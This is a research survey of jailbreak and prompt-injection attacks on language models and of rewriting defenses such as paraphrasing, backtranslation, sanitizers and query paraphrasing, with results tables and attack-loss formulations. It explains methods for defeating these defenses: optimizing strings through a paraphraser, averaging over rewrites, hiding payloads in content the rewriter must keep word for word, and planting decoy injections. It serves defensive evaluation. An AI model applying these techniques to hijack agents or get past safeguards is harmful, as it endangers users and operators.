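Much of the progress has come from small changes to existing methods. GCG differs from an earlier attack, AutoPrompt, mainly in testing swaps at many positions per step instead of one. With the same number of tests, that change raised the success rate for making Vicuna output an exact string from 25% to 88%. Faster-GCG penalizes distant tokens, favors more promising swaps on the shortlist and avoids testing the same suffix twice. Li and colleagues reduced the number of evaluations from 256,000 to 32,000 and the running time by a factor of seven. With 32,000 evaluations, their attack succeeded 78% of the time on average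 across five models released between 2023 and 2026.

Optimizers are hard to compare when each team tests its own on different models with different budgets. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) ran 14 of them under the same conditions, using four recent open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters, 15 harmful requests and three random starts per request. Each optimizer was limited to $3 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations per run, about as many as one original GCG run. The table shows how five of them ranked by the lowest loss they reached, averaged over all runs.

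| Optimizer | How it chooses swaps | Average rank out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | GCG with different sampling of candidates | About 3 |
| MAC | GCG with gradients carried over from earlier steps | About 3.5 |
| GCG | Gradient shortlist, then tests | About 4.5 |
| RAL | PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient | About 5 |
| HotFlip | Gradient alone, without tests | Last |

PAL's lead over GCG was statistically significant, while MAC's was not. Ranks don't measure how much stronger PAL is, but optimizers that reached a lower loss also tended to produce more successful jailbreaks. Testing a defense only with the original GCG therefore means using a weaker attack than the same computing budget allows.

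The bottom two rows help explain why text is hard to attack. RAL roughly matches GCG without using the gradient, while HotFlip, which relies entirely on the gradient, comes last, so most of GCG's strength seems to come from testing candidates. RAL's result is consistent with *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which described optimization over text as "extremely inefficient and close to random search".

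Attack software has also improved. Ben-Tov and Sharif's version of GCG completes 500 steps against a 12-billion-parameter model in about an hour on one graphics processor, while a popular older program takes two and a half hours. In *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026), AI agents designed new text optimizers that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods.

Even so, a person's idea can matter more than the optimizer. Ben-Tov and Sharif placed requests in a jailbreak template that other researchers had written by hand. Without optimization, the template scored 72% on their measure of jailbreak success, compared with 2% for a meaningless suffix. Optimizing a suffix inside the template added at most about six points. Rando and colleagues see this as a general difference between the fields. Optimization produced the strongest attacks on image classifiers, while human experts often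 devise the best attacks on language models.

### Searching without a gradient through the rewriter

Language models can now imitate some of what those experts do. In searches such as PAIR, an attacking model rewords its prompt based on the whole defended system's answer or a score for that answer. The search doesn't need to predict how changing one token would affect the paraphrase, so it doesn't matter that the rewriter samples discrete text or changes its length.

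Reinforcement learning uses the same feedback to train the attacking model. Let $\pi_\phi(x)$ be the probability that an attacking model with parameters $\phi$ writes the prompt $x$, and let $R$ be the score for the final answer. A standard identity gives the gradient of the average score:

$$\nabla_\phi \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\phi}\big[R(f(g(x)))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\phi}\big[R(f(g(x)))\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(x)\big]$$

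The rewriter $g$ and the defended model $f$ appear on the right-hand side only inside the score, so the attacker only needs to compute the gradient of the attacking model, which the attacker owns. The attacker samples many prompts, scores the answers and adjusts $\phi$ so that prompts with high scores become more likely. If the rewriter makes random choices, averaging the scores also averages over those choices, much as EOT averages over a purifier's choices.

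Ben-Tov and Sharif note that a search guided by a language model can find only the kinds of text that the model would write. They also note that training an attacker by reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, although the trained model can then attack many requests. Training also needs some early success, because if every prompt scores zero, the right-hand side of the equation is zero and the attacker learns nothing. A score that gives credit for partly helpful answers makes this less likely.

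Unlike GCG, an attacking model also usually writes its prompts in ordinary sentences, which a paraphraser is supposed to preserve.

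## What happens when the attack lies in the meaning of the text?

Rewriting is much less reliable against attacks written in ordinary language, because a paraphrase tends to keep whatever made the attack work. Rewriters that strip away a disguise and state the request plainly do better, but they can also remove details that honest users need.

### What a perfect rewriter would return

A perfect image purifier would return the original photograph, but a jailbreak has no such original. Rando and colleagues trace the difference to what counts as a failure. Whether "dog" is a wrong answer depends on the picture, so researchers had to stop the attacker from changing the picture's subject. A language model's designers want it never to produce certain material, so any prompt that elicits it counts as a successful attack, with no limit on what the prompt says. The nearest thing to a clean original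 is the forbidden request in plain words, which the attacker may have buried in a long story or never stated.

Some researchers think the defender's job is easier here, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs and doesn't need the right answer for every input. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it is hard even to define what avoiding those outputs would require.

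### Does the attack survive a faithful rewrite?

The case against rewriting defenses fits into a short argument:

1. A rewriter preserves the meaning of a prompt.
2. A semantic attack works through the meaning of the prompt.
3. Therefore, the attack survives the rewrite.

Pratap and colleagues make this argument about Semantic Smoothing, which rewrites a prompt in several ways and takes a vote. They call a jailbreak semantic if it is fluent text with ordinary perplexity and contains no short passage whose removal would stop it from working. A request with a GCG suffix meets neither condition.

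The argument works only if "meaning" refers to the same thing in both premises. Suppose a prompt puts a forbidden request in a story where a kindly expert explains the procedure to a student. The prompt's meaning includes the request, the story and the tone. A paraphraser that keeps all three leaves the attack intact, but one that keeps only the request gives the model something it has probably learned to refuse.

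The exact wording can matter to a fluent attack too. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defense that compares prompts with known jailbreaks. The researchers tested it by having a language model swap synonyms into 1,440 jailbreaks until they no longer resembled the known ones. The reworded prompts succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the originals. Among prompts that got past the defense's input check, success fell from about 71% to 42%, which suggests that the rewording weakened the attacks themselves, though only 48 reworded prompts got that far.

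### Restating the request plainly

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested several rewriters on fluent attacks. They trained a model to reword forbidden requests using 40 persuasion techniques, such as appeals to logic or expert authority. For each of 50 requests, they tried one technique after another until the target complied, going through the list up to ten times. They passed the prompts through the rewriters only after finishing them, so the attacks were static.

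The table gives attack success on three models from 2023. The last column is GPT-4's score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary prompts.

| Rewriter | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Retokenization | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
| Paraphrase | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Summary by an ordinary model | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summary by a specially trained model | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

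Paraphrasing lowered attack success by about a third on GPT-4 and by nearly two-thirds on Llama 2. Zeng and colleagues suspect that more capable models understand altered text better, so persuasion still works on them after a rewrite. In one example, GPT-4 complied with a paraphrase that kept an emotional appeal almost sentence by sentence, but refused when the trained summarizer reduced the same prompt to a one-line request.

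Zeng and colleagues had trained that summarizer on pairs of plain requests and their persuasive versions, which gave it an advantage against this attack. But it also cut PAIR's success on GPT-4 from 54% to 6%, so it seems to have learned something more general than how to undo persuasion. Using it lowered GPT-4's quality score by about a quarter.

A rewriter that strips context has to decide which context is there to disguise a harmful request. Wang, Wan and Wang (2026) point out in *SRD-GUARD* that a research purpose or a fictional setting can be a real part of one request and a cover for another, and that no clear linguistic boundary separates the two. Their defense writes five plainer versions of each prompt, and four models score the risk of every version and of the original. The system blocks the prompt if the average score for any version is high. In borderline cases, it checks whether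 the plain versions look riskier than the original. If they do, it sends the riskiest one to the target model with a warning, because the model is more likely to recognize and refuse that version.

Against three kinds of jailbreak, SRD-Guard stopped 91% of attacks on an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 and all attacks on another model. Because the Llama 3 version was uncensored, most of its protection probably came from blocking prompts rather than the model's own refusals. The attackers had no access to the defense. SRD-Guard refused 8% and 12% of harmless prompts chosen to look harmful, only about two percentage points more than the models refused without it.

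### Guessing the request from the answer

Backtranslation looks for the request in the model's answer instead of in the prompt. The attacker writes the prompt but not the answer, so the disguise is less likely to carry over. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, describe the following steps:

1. The target model answers the original prompt. If it refuses, the process ends there.
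2. A second model reads only the answer and guesses what request could have led to it.
3. The target model answers the guessed request.
4. If it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt as well. Otherwise, the user receives the original answer.

If the jailbreak worked, the answer contains the harmful material, and the second model can usually infer a plain request from it. A persuasive story in the prompt doesn't help the attacker at this stage unless it also shapes the answer.

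A bad guess can make the system refuse a harmless prompt, especially since the second model has instructions to choose the most harmful request that fits. Wang, Bai and colleagues therefore check whether the guessed request $S'$ really explains the answer, whose first $N$ tokens are $O_1, \ldots, O_N$:

$$l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_M(O_i \mid S', O_1, \ldots, O_{i-1})$$

Here $P_M$ is the probability that the target model assigns to each token. If $l$ is below −2 (a typical probability of about 14% per token), the system ignores the guess and returns the original answer.

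The table gives attack success for prompts made without access to the defended system, using 50 forbidden requests.

| Attack | Model | No defense | Paraphrase | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Vicuna | 92% | 16% | 2% |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 92% | 20% | 6% |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna | 96% | 70% | 4% |
| Persuasive prompts | GPT-3.5 | 92% | 62% | 30% |

Backtranslation outperformed paraphrasing in every row, by the widest margin against AutoDAN, whose prompts are fluent. But the scoring was lenient toward the defenses. Except for the persuasive prompts, which had a different judge, an attack succeeded only if the answer received the maximum harmfulness rating of 10, so a 9 counted as a successful defense.

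Wang, Bai and colleagues also let PAIR query the defended system. PAIR's success rate rose from 6% to 44% on Vicuna, from 12% to 24% on GPT-3.5 and from 2% to 6% on Llama 2. Vicuna had received no particular safety training, and backtranslation can't work unless the target model refuses harmful requests that are stated plainly.

The researchers did not run GCG or AutoDAN against the defended system. Both require the probability of a chosen output, which is hard to define for a process with several stages. The difficulty of running standard attacks isn't evidence that no attack would work, as with the long loop in Defense-GAN. Backtranslation can also fail if the second model can't interpret the answer, for example because the attack uses a cipher.

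Harmless prompts that pass the check get the same answer they would have received without a defense. The MT-Bench score fell only from 8.71 to 8.60 for GPT-3.5, but from 6.80 to 6.34 for Vicuna, a larger loss than paraphrasing caused. Vicuna's average response time rose from 42 to 87 seconds. Stopping the second answer after 20 tokens, by which point a refusal is usually clear, reduced that to 50 seconds.

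Later defenses also use a rewrite only as a test. In *SAID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the target model lists the core aims of a prompt and responds to each separately. If it refuses any of them, the system rejects the prompt. Otherwise, it answers the original prompt. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trains a model to summarize its intended answer and check the summary before replying. The check passed a harmful summary for 8.0% of PAIR prompts, 1.3% of persuasive prompts and none of the undisguised requests.

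### An audit with public jailbreaks

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of six defenses on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, Discord and GitHub. Most used role-play, invented personas or hypothetical scenarios. The attackers did not know which defense was in place, and nobody optimized the prompts against any of the defenses.

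With no defense, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts. Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56, so the average compliance rate of 13.33% comes entirely from these two models. The table covers the five defenses tested on single prompts.

| Defense | What it does | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24% | 56% | 13.33% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewrites the prompt seven ways and takes a vote | 32% | 62.5% | 16.00% |
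| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in ten copies and takes a vote | 38% | 49% | 15.17% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and checks what remains | 20% | 43% | 13.16% |
| Perplexity filter | Looks for improbable text | 11% | 52% | 11.53% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote | 36% | 28% | 10.66% |

Semantic Smoothing let through 192 of 1,200 attacks (16%), compared with 80 of 600 (13.3%) without a defense. The increase is not statistically significant. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.14, so if the defense had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The evidence is weaker than this p-value suggests, because the test assumes that the trials are independent, but the same 100 prompts were reused across the models.

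Other results in the audit also suggest a lot of noise. On Gemma 4, attack success was 0% without a defense and 5% with the perplexity filter. Since the filter can only block prompts, the increase probably came from variation between runs or from errors by the model that judged the answers.

The audit therefore doesn't establish that Semantic Smoothing makes models less safe, but it is evidence against the large benefits that Ji and colleagues reported for GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. On the two vulnerable models, average attack success was 40% without the defense and 47% with it.

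The votes also fit the meaning-preservation argument. Before looking at the data, Pratap and colleagues predicted that the seven rewrites of a prompt would tend to succeed or fail together, and they did. If every rewrite preserves the same story, the extra rewrites add little.

Self-Denoised Smoothing is a partial exception. It halved attack success on Granite, a drop too large to be chance, perhaps because hiding words sometimes removed enough of the role-play to make the attack fail. On Phi-4, attack success rose from 24% to 36%, though this could be chance.

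The audit tested its sixth defense, a monitor that watches a whole conversation, against attacks that spread a request over four messages. The attacks succeeded 42% of the time on average, and 76% of the time against DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-prompt attack. This wasn't a test of rewriting, but it suggests that restating requests plainly has a limit, because a rewriter that processes one harmless-looking message at a time has no forbidden request to uncover.

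### Text classification

Text classification is the closest parallel to the image setting because each text has a true label that the attack shouldn't change. For example, a spammer wants a message that gets past the filter but is still spam.

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, built two attacks of this kind against classifiers based on GPT-4o and Llama 3. In the more elaborate attack, one language model explains why the classifier gave a text its label, such as spam. A second model uses the explanation to write instructions for disguising the text, a third rewrites it, and a fourth scores how similar the result is to the original. The process repeats up to eight times, stopping when the classifier makes a mistake and the similarity score is high enough. This attack succeeded on 47–97% of texts with GPT-4o and 61–100% with Llama 3, depending on the dataset.

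The researchers then had GPT-4o paraphrase the successful adversarial texts. The table shows how often paraphrasing restored the correct label. Each range covers both attacks and both classifiers.

| Type of text | Correct label restored |
|---|---|
| Spam | 14–40% |
| Hateful or toxic comments | 0–8% |
| Fake news | 0–10% |

Paraphrasing worked better against a cruder attack that inserted instructions and a fake answer into the text. On one spam dataset with Llama 3, it restored the correct label in 88.5% of those cases. A paraphrase can disrupt inserted instructions, but there is no particular reason to expect it to undo an attack that disguises the content in fluent language. With hateful comments, it may even help the attack, since language models tend to soften offensive language when they reword it.

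These low recovery rates partly reflect a problem with the attacks, which can change a text's true label. Sultana and colleagues found that some adversarial texts were less hateful or toxic than the originals. In one fake news example, a claim that a congressman was responsible for a federal loan guarantee became a claim that he had supported it, which may have a different truth value. In such cases the classifier's new label could be correct. Image attacks limit pixel changes to keep the true label the same, but a similarity score from a language model doesn't guarantee this for text.

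The spam results are easier to interpret. The attack often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders, but a spammer could put them back and the message would still serve its original purpose. Paraphrasing restored the correct label for fewer than half of the texts, even though the attacker hadn't prepared for paraphrasing.

### Injections that resemble the document

Prompt injection can be closer to the image case than a jailbreak is. If an attacker adds text to an existing document, a clean original exists, and a perfect rewriter would return it. But to do that, the rewriter has to distinguish the added text from the rest, which is difficult.

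*PARSE* (Pai, 2026) tested this on excerpts of up to 500 words from 122 real documents, including company filings, US federal regulations and medical abstracts. For each document, a language model wrote a task and an injection that used the document's professional vocabulary, and no person checked either. The table shows how often the injection succeeded and how often an AI agent completed the user's task.

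| Defense | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 91.8% |
| Paraphrase | 24.6% | 82.8% |
| Markers around the retrieved text | 18.9% | 92.6% |
| PARSE | 15.6% | 86.9% |

Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on attacks, although it had cut their success by 55–84% in Pai's earlier tests on synthetic documents. It also lost information. For example, one paraphrase of a company's sales report replaced every figure with a general statement about strong growth, so an agent could no longer calculate the growth rate.

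PARSE tries to rewrite only what looks suspicious. It scores how likely each sentence is to be an injection, adjusting for the type of document because words such as "shall" are normal in a regulation. It also lists the document's facts. It then neutralizes the most suspicious sentences, lightly edits doubtful ones and keeps the rest word for word. Finally, it checks that every listed fact is still there.

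PARSE had the lowest attack success, but the evidence for it is modest. Its p-value of 0.014 is above the 0.007 threshold that Pai set to account for seven comparisons. It beat marking the retrieved text, which requires no rewriting, by four documents out of 122. PARSE also sent 59% of the test documents to an ordinary paraphraser because they contained few instructions or recommendations, even though paraphrasing alone had shown no benefit.

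Pai did not test PARSE against attackers who know how it works, but describes an obvious way they could exploit it. An attacker could phrase an instruction as a fact, for example by stating that an audit requires sending certain data to a certain address. If PARSE adds that statement to its list of facts, it will require the rewritten document to include it.

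## What happens when attackers adapt to the rewriter?

Attackers who adapt to a rewriting defense usually succeed much more often than static attacks do. In the clearest test so far, an attack designed to get past a paraphraser hijacked a small AI agent 54% of the time, compared with 8% for an attack that didn't account for the paraphraser. Most of the evidence comes from small models, and the strongest results come from attackers who could inspect the whole system.

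### Making the paraphraser repeat the attack

Jain and colleagues described a way to attack a paraphraser without optimizing through both models at once. The attacker first finds a text $s$ that makes the protected model $f$ begin a cooperative answer $y$. The attacker then looks for a prompt $x$ that makes the paraphraser $g$ output $s$. The two losses are

$$L_1(s) = -\log p_f(y \mid s), \qquad L_2(x) = -\log p_g(s \mid x)$$

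GCG already minimizes losses of this form. The attacker chooses the desired paraphrase before the second search, so they don't need to pass a gradient through sampled words or guess which part of the prompt produced which part of the paraphrase. The searches also run one after the other, so the compute they require adds instead of multiplying.

Jain and colleagues tried the second step with Llama 2 7B as the paraphraser. GCG found a prompt that made the model return all ten tokens of a chosen adversarial string. The researchers concluded that existing optimizers seem able to attack a paraphraser, at least with full access to it.

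Jain and colleagues gave only this one example and no success rate. The string was also half as long as the suffixes in their main tests, and a longer string is less likely to survive if the paraphraser samples its words. If the paraphraser reproduces each token with 95% probability, a 10-token string survives intact 60% of the time and a 20-token string only 36%. They expected the attack to be harder when the attacker doesn't know the paraphraser or its instructions, and left that case to future work.

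Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) carried out the complete attack in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They studied prompt injection against agents that call tools, for example to read a product review. The planted instruction tells the agent to call a second, harmful tool. They tested 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, half aimed at harming the user directly, such as by making a payment, and half at stealing data. An attack counted as successful only if the agent issued the harmful tool calls, which is easier to score reliably than whether an answer is harmful.

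One agent was Vicuna 7B with instructions for using tools, and the other was a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to use them. The researchers tested eight defenses on the first but only six on the second, because the other two didn't suit its fixed message format. They gave the attacker every model's parameters and every defense's exact instructions. To attack the paraphrasing defense, they optimized one string to make the agent follow the planted instruction, then a second to make the paraphraser output both the first string and the instruction.

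| Attack | Defense | Vicuna agent | Llama 3 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction only | None | 56% | 9% |
| String optimized without the defense | Paraphrasing | 53% | 8% |
| String optimized for the defense | Paraphrasing | 79% | 54% |
| String optimized without the defense | Perplexity filter | 24% | 22% |
| String optimized for the defense | Perplexity filter | 76% | 61% |

The first two rows are nearly the same. Paraphrasing seems to have removed any effect the unadapted string added but left the planted instruction about as effective as before, much as in 2023 it returned jailbreaks to the rate for undisguised requests. On the Llama agent, someone who tested only with the unadapted string would have reported 8% and probably called the defense a success. With 100 cases, the 54% could be off by about ten points, but chance can't explain a rise from 8% to 54%.

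The perplexity filter failed too, although GCG strings had rarely gotten past a similar one in 2023. Zhan and colleagues used a later optimizer that builds the string from left to right and keeps it readable. The filter caught 65% of ordinary GCG strings but only 1% of the readable ones. This fits the suspicion that the 2023 result was due more to a weak optimizer than to a strong filter.

Every adaptive attack on either agent succeeded more than half the time. These figures may be a little low, because the researchers optimized the strings only for the agent's first action. Stealing data took two actions, and the strings helped little with the second.

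However, the paraphraser was the agent's own base model, so the attacker had to control only one small model, in both roles, and could use the same tokenizer for each. A larger paraphraser might be harder to steer into copying a meaningless string. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defense alone, so they don't know how well the attack would work against a paraphraser followed by a filter.

The attack works because the paraphraser is a language model and can follow instructions that the attacker puts in the text. Most image purifiers, such as JPEG compression, don't have this weakness. The nearest parallel is diffusion purifiers, which an attacker can also use to fool the classifier.

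### A weak test of retokenization

Jain and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack on BPE-dropout, the random retokenization step. They restricted the adversarial string to single characters separated by spaces, which leaves the tokenizer with few merges to skip. The string should then be tokenized in much the same way with or without the defense.

| Model | Adaptive string, no defense | Adaptive string, 40% dropout | Original string, 40% dropout | Plain request, 40% dropout |
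|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 7% | 11% | 52% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 77% | 50% | 52% | 33% |
| Falcon | 87% | 81% | 78% | 73% |

The adaptive attack did no better overall than the original one, but its results on Vicuna are not evidence that retokenization is hard to beat, because the adaptive string achieved almost nothing there even without a defense. A plain request to the undefended model already succeeded 6% of the time. Restricting the attack to single characters probably made the search much less effective, because the optimizer had far fewer tokens to choose from.

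The comparison is fairer on Guanaco, because the adaptive string worked on the undefended model. Dropout still cut its success rate from 77% to 50%, so the string was less resistant to dropout than intended. Llama-style tokenizers usually combine a space and the letter after it into one token, and dropout may have split those tokens.

The researchers optimized the string with dropout switched off, guessing which kind of string would survive it. A stronger attack would score each candidate over many random tokenizations and keep those that work on average, as EOT does for images. ME-Net's designers treated the failure of their own tailored attacks as evidence of robustness. Jain and colleagues were more careful and didn't claim that retokenization was secure.

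### Rewriting the search query

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) did optimize over a rewriter's random choices. They studied systems that search a collection of documents before answering a question. An embedding model turns the question and each document into lists of numbers, and the system gives the language model the five documents most similar to the question. A planted document can hijack the model only if it is one of those five, and the researchers' planted documents never were without special preparation.

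Attackers can add a short optimized prefix to a planted document to make it more similar to an expected question. Finding the prefix requires only the embedding model's outputs, and cost about $0.21 per question with one commercial model. With ten-token prefixes, the planted document reached the top five results for 94% of questions, averaged over 11 datasets.

A defender can try to disrupt the match by paraphrasing the question before the search. Chang and colleagues tested this with a small T5 model that produced five paraphrases of each question. The defense typically lowered the attack's success rate by less than ten percentage points, and on eight datasets the planted document still reached the top five more than 90% of the time. On MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, the rate fell only from 69.8% to 67.9%.

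The exception was TREC-COVID, a collection of coronavirus research, where the rate fell from 88% in the main test to about 44%. Many documents in such a collection are relevant to any one question, so a planted document may be outranked after only a small drop in similarity.

The attacker then adapted by optimizing the prefix against the average embedding of several paraphrases. Suppose that every embedding has length one. Let $e_d$ be the embedding of the planted document, $e_i$ that of the $i$-th paraphrase, and $\bar{e}$ the average of the $e_i$. The similarity that the attacker maximizes is

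$$\frac{e_d \cdot \bar{e}}{\|\bar{e}\|} = \frac{1}{\|\bar{e}\|}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_d \cdot e_i\right)$$

The part in parentheses is the document's average similarity to the paraphrases, and the factor in front doesn't depend on the document, so maximizing that average also maximizes the whole expression. This is a text form of EOT that averages over the defense's possible rewrites instead of random image transformations, and it doesn't need a gradient. Chang and colleagues then tested the prefix on paraphrases they hadn't used in the search, which guards against fitting the attack to a few particular rewrites.

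Adapting to the paraphrasing restored the attack on all 11 datasets. On SciDocs, a set of scientific papers, the success rate rose from 95.8% to 97.6%. On MS MARCO it reached 79.1%, compared with 69.8% without a defense. Results on MS MARCO varied by about 14 points between random starts, so this difference doesn't show that paraphrasing helped the attacker.

This defense was easier to beat than a paraphraser that rewrites the attacker's text, because it changed only the question and the planted document reached the embedding model exactly as the attacker wrote it. A good paraphrase also keeps the question's meaning, and embedding models are built to give texts with similar meanings similar numbers. Rewriting the documents could do more. Masking exactly the optimized tokens noticeably reduced retrieval, while masking the same number of random tokens had almost no effect. The researchers did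 not test a paraphraser on the documents.

Another of their experiments happened to include much stronger rewriters. Agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often reworded the question before searching an employee's e-mail. Although the researchers had optimized the prefixes only for the original wording, the planted e-mail still reached the top five at least 98% of the time. The test covered just ten questions, but it suggests that the small T5 model wasn't the only reason query paraphrasing failed.

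After a prompt injection is retrieved, the language model still has to follow it. In the same experiment, the planted instructions achieved their goal between 0% and 92% of the time, depending on the task and the model. The query-paraphrasing results measure only whether the attacker's document reached the model.

### Rewriting what an agent reads

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) use a second language model, the sanitizer, to rewrite text that may come from an attacker. It reads everything a tool returns, removes suspected instructions and passes on the cleaned version. Unlike an ordinary paraphraser, it also receives the user's request, which gives it some basis for deciding what to keep.

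The sanitizer performed very well against static attacks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, it cut the success rate of a standard attack against GPT-4o from 57.7% to 0.02%. On three other benchmarks the rate fell to 0%, 0.3% and 16.3%, and the researchers attributed most of the 16.3% to faulty scoring. The sanitizer reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 83.0% to 67.7%, but it helped the agent complete more of the user's tasks under attack.

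Bhagwatkar and colleagues suspected that the benchmarks' attacks were too easy, so they built a harder test with three stages. Each stage ran only on the cases where the earlier ones had failed. They used AgentDojo's Slack tasks, in which the agent works in an office chat program.

| Stage | Attack | Added success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard benchmark attack | 0 points |
| 2 | Seven templates that disguise the instruction as harmless or trusted text | 12.5 points |
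| 3 | A language model that revises the attack for ten rounds, using feedback from the defense | 17.5 points |
| | Total | 30.0% |

A defense that had looked perfect on these tasks failed in nearly a third of cases. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to detect and filter injections, did much worse, failing in 75.5%.

The researchers write that the sanitizer had non-trivial failures only in the third stage, but the fixed templates had already succeeded in one case out of eight. An attacker could use these templates without any feedback.

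The third stage wasn't especially strong either. The attacking model had only ten rounds and little information about the sanitizer beyond a one-line description and the replies to its earlier attempts. An attacker with the sanitizer's full instructions or a longer search might do better. But someone who plants text on a web page wouldn't normally see how the sanitizer responded unless they could run a copy of it.

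In one successful attack, the planted text contained an obvious fake injection next to the real instruction, which was disguised as a verified message from the user. The sanitizer deleted the decoy and kept the real instruction. In a separate example, the researchers wrote an injection in Braille. The sanitizer's explanation included a warning that Braille could hide something, but its output contained the instruction in ordinary English, and the agent booked a hotel that the user hadn't asked for.

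Attackers can hide a payload in content that the rewriter has to preserve. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection in agents, includes a rewriter told to return only neutral, factual information. To keep documents usable, it must copy code, file paths, structured data and numbers word for word. An attacker who knows that rule has an obvious reason to put the payload in one of those parts.

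Other kinds of defenses also show a gap between static and adaptive results. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that small changes to an attack could get past many defenses that had done well on static tests.

### Which rewriters have faced adaptive attacks?

The table also includes Semantic Smoothing and backtranslation, two defenses from earlier sections. Their designers let an attacking model query the defended system. Percentages are attack success rates.

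| Defense and test | Attacker's access | Models | Adaptive result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing, Jain and colleagues | Full | Llama 2 7B as paraphraser | Paraphraser returned a chosen ten-token string | One example, no success rate |
| Retokenization, Jain and colleagues | Full, but optimized without the defense | Three models of about 7B | No better overall than the original attack | Attack barely worked on undefended Vicuna |
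| Paraphrasing, Zhan and colleagues | Full | Vicuna 7B, Llama 3 8B | 79%, 54% | Agent's own model did the paraphrasing |
| Semantic Smoothing, Ji and colleagues | Queries | Vicuna, a small open model | 34% and 42% for two attacks | Attacks not designed for this defense |
| Backtranslation, Wang, Bai and colleagues | Queries | Vicuna, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 | 44%, 24%, 6% | One kind of attack, lenient scoring |
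| Query paraphrasing, Chang and colleagues | Embedding outputs and sample paraphrases | Small T5 paraphraser, 139M embedding model | Retrieval fully restored | Attacker's text not rewritten, hijacking not measured |
| Sanitizer, Bhagwatkar and colleagues | Short description and feedback | GPT-4o | 30% | One set of tasks, ten rounds |

Attackers with full access to models of seven or eight billion parameters had the highest success rates. The only commercial models in the table are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and neither is newer than 2024. In the tests on those two models, the attacker could keep trying and see how the defended system responded.

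None of these tests combined a current frontier model with a strong rewriter that the attacker could neither inspect nor query. A company might well deploy such a system, but these studies provide little evidence about how secure it would be. The closest result is the 30% against the sanitizer, which came from a short search by an attacker who knew little about the defense but got feedback from it.

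## Do randomness, secrecy or cost make a rewriter secure?

Randomness, secrecy and high computing demands can all make a rewriter harder to attack, but none of them makes it secure. A random rewriter gives a persistent attacker extra chances, and attacks developed on a similar public model may work against a secret one. Beating a rewriter takes much more computation than most attacks on images, but very little by the standards of cryptography.

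### Repeated attempts

A paraphraser normally samples its words at random, so an attacker can resubmit the same prompt and get a new paraphrase, as with DiffPure. If an attack gets through 30% of the time, independently on each attempt, at least one of five attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-0.3)^5 \approx 0.83$$

The attacker doesn't have to change the prompt or learn anything from the failures. Someone who plants a prompt injection on a web page doesn't even have to resubmit it, because every agent that reads the page produces a new paraphrase.

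Retrying the same attack helps an attacker against a random defense. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, after research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it. If a random classifier labels an attacked image correctly with probability $p$, it labels it correctly $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$, which shrinks with every attempt. A deterministic version, which makes its random choices once and reuses them, is as accurate on average on the first attempt, but it labels the same image the same way every time, so the attacker gains nothing by retrying.

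The researchers tested this on a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. On CIFAR-10, the random version lost accuracy as the number of attack attempts grew, even with 100 copies per vote. The deterministic version's accuracy stayed flat.

An operator could make a paraphraser deterministic in the same way, but this would probably help less. Changing one word of a prompt can change the whole paraphrase, so an attacker could get a different one with a trivial edit. The attacker that Lucas and colleagues studied only resubmitted the same input.

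The 83% figure also holds only if every prompt has the same 30% chance of success on each attempt. An average success rate of 30% could instead mean that 30% of prompts always work and the rest never do, in which case five attempts are no better than one. A tester has to submit each prompt several times to tell these cases apart. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, the seven rewrites of a prompt tended to succeed or fail together, which suggests that fluent jailbreaks are closer to the second case. Neither retrying by the attacker nor voting by the defender would then help much.

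If the rewrites are independent, the defender can benefit from generating several and taking a majority vote, as Semantic Smoothing does. A vote over five rewrites cuts the attacker's chance of success from 30% to 16%. But the vote's outcome is also random, so an attacker who submits the same prompt five times gets through at least once 59% of the time.

With image purifiers, voting may mostly benefit ordinary users. Lee and Kim found that combining several purification runs improved accuracy on ordinary images but left robust accuracy about the same.

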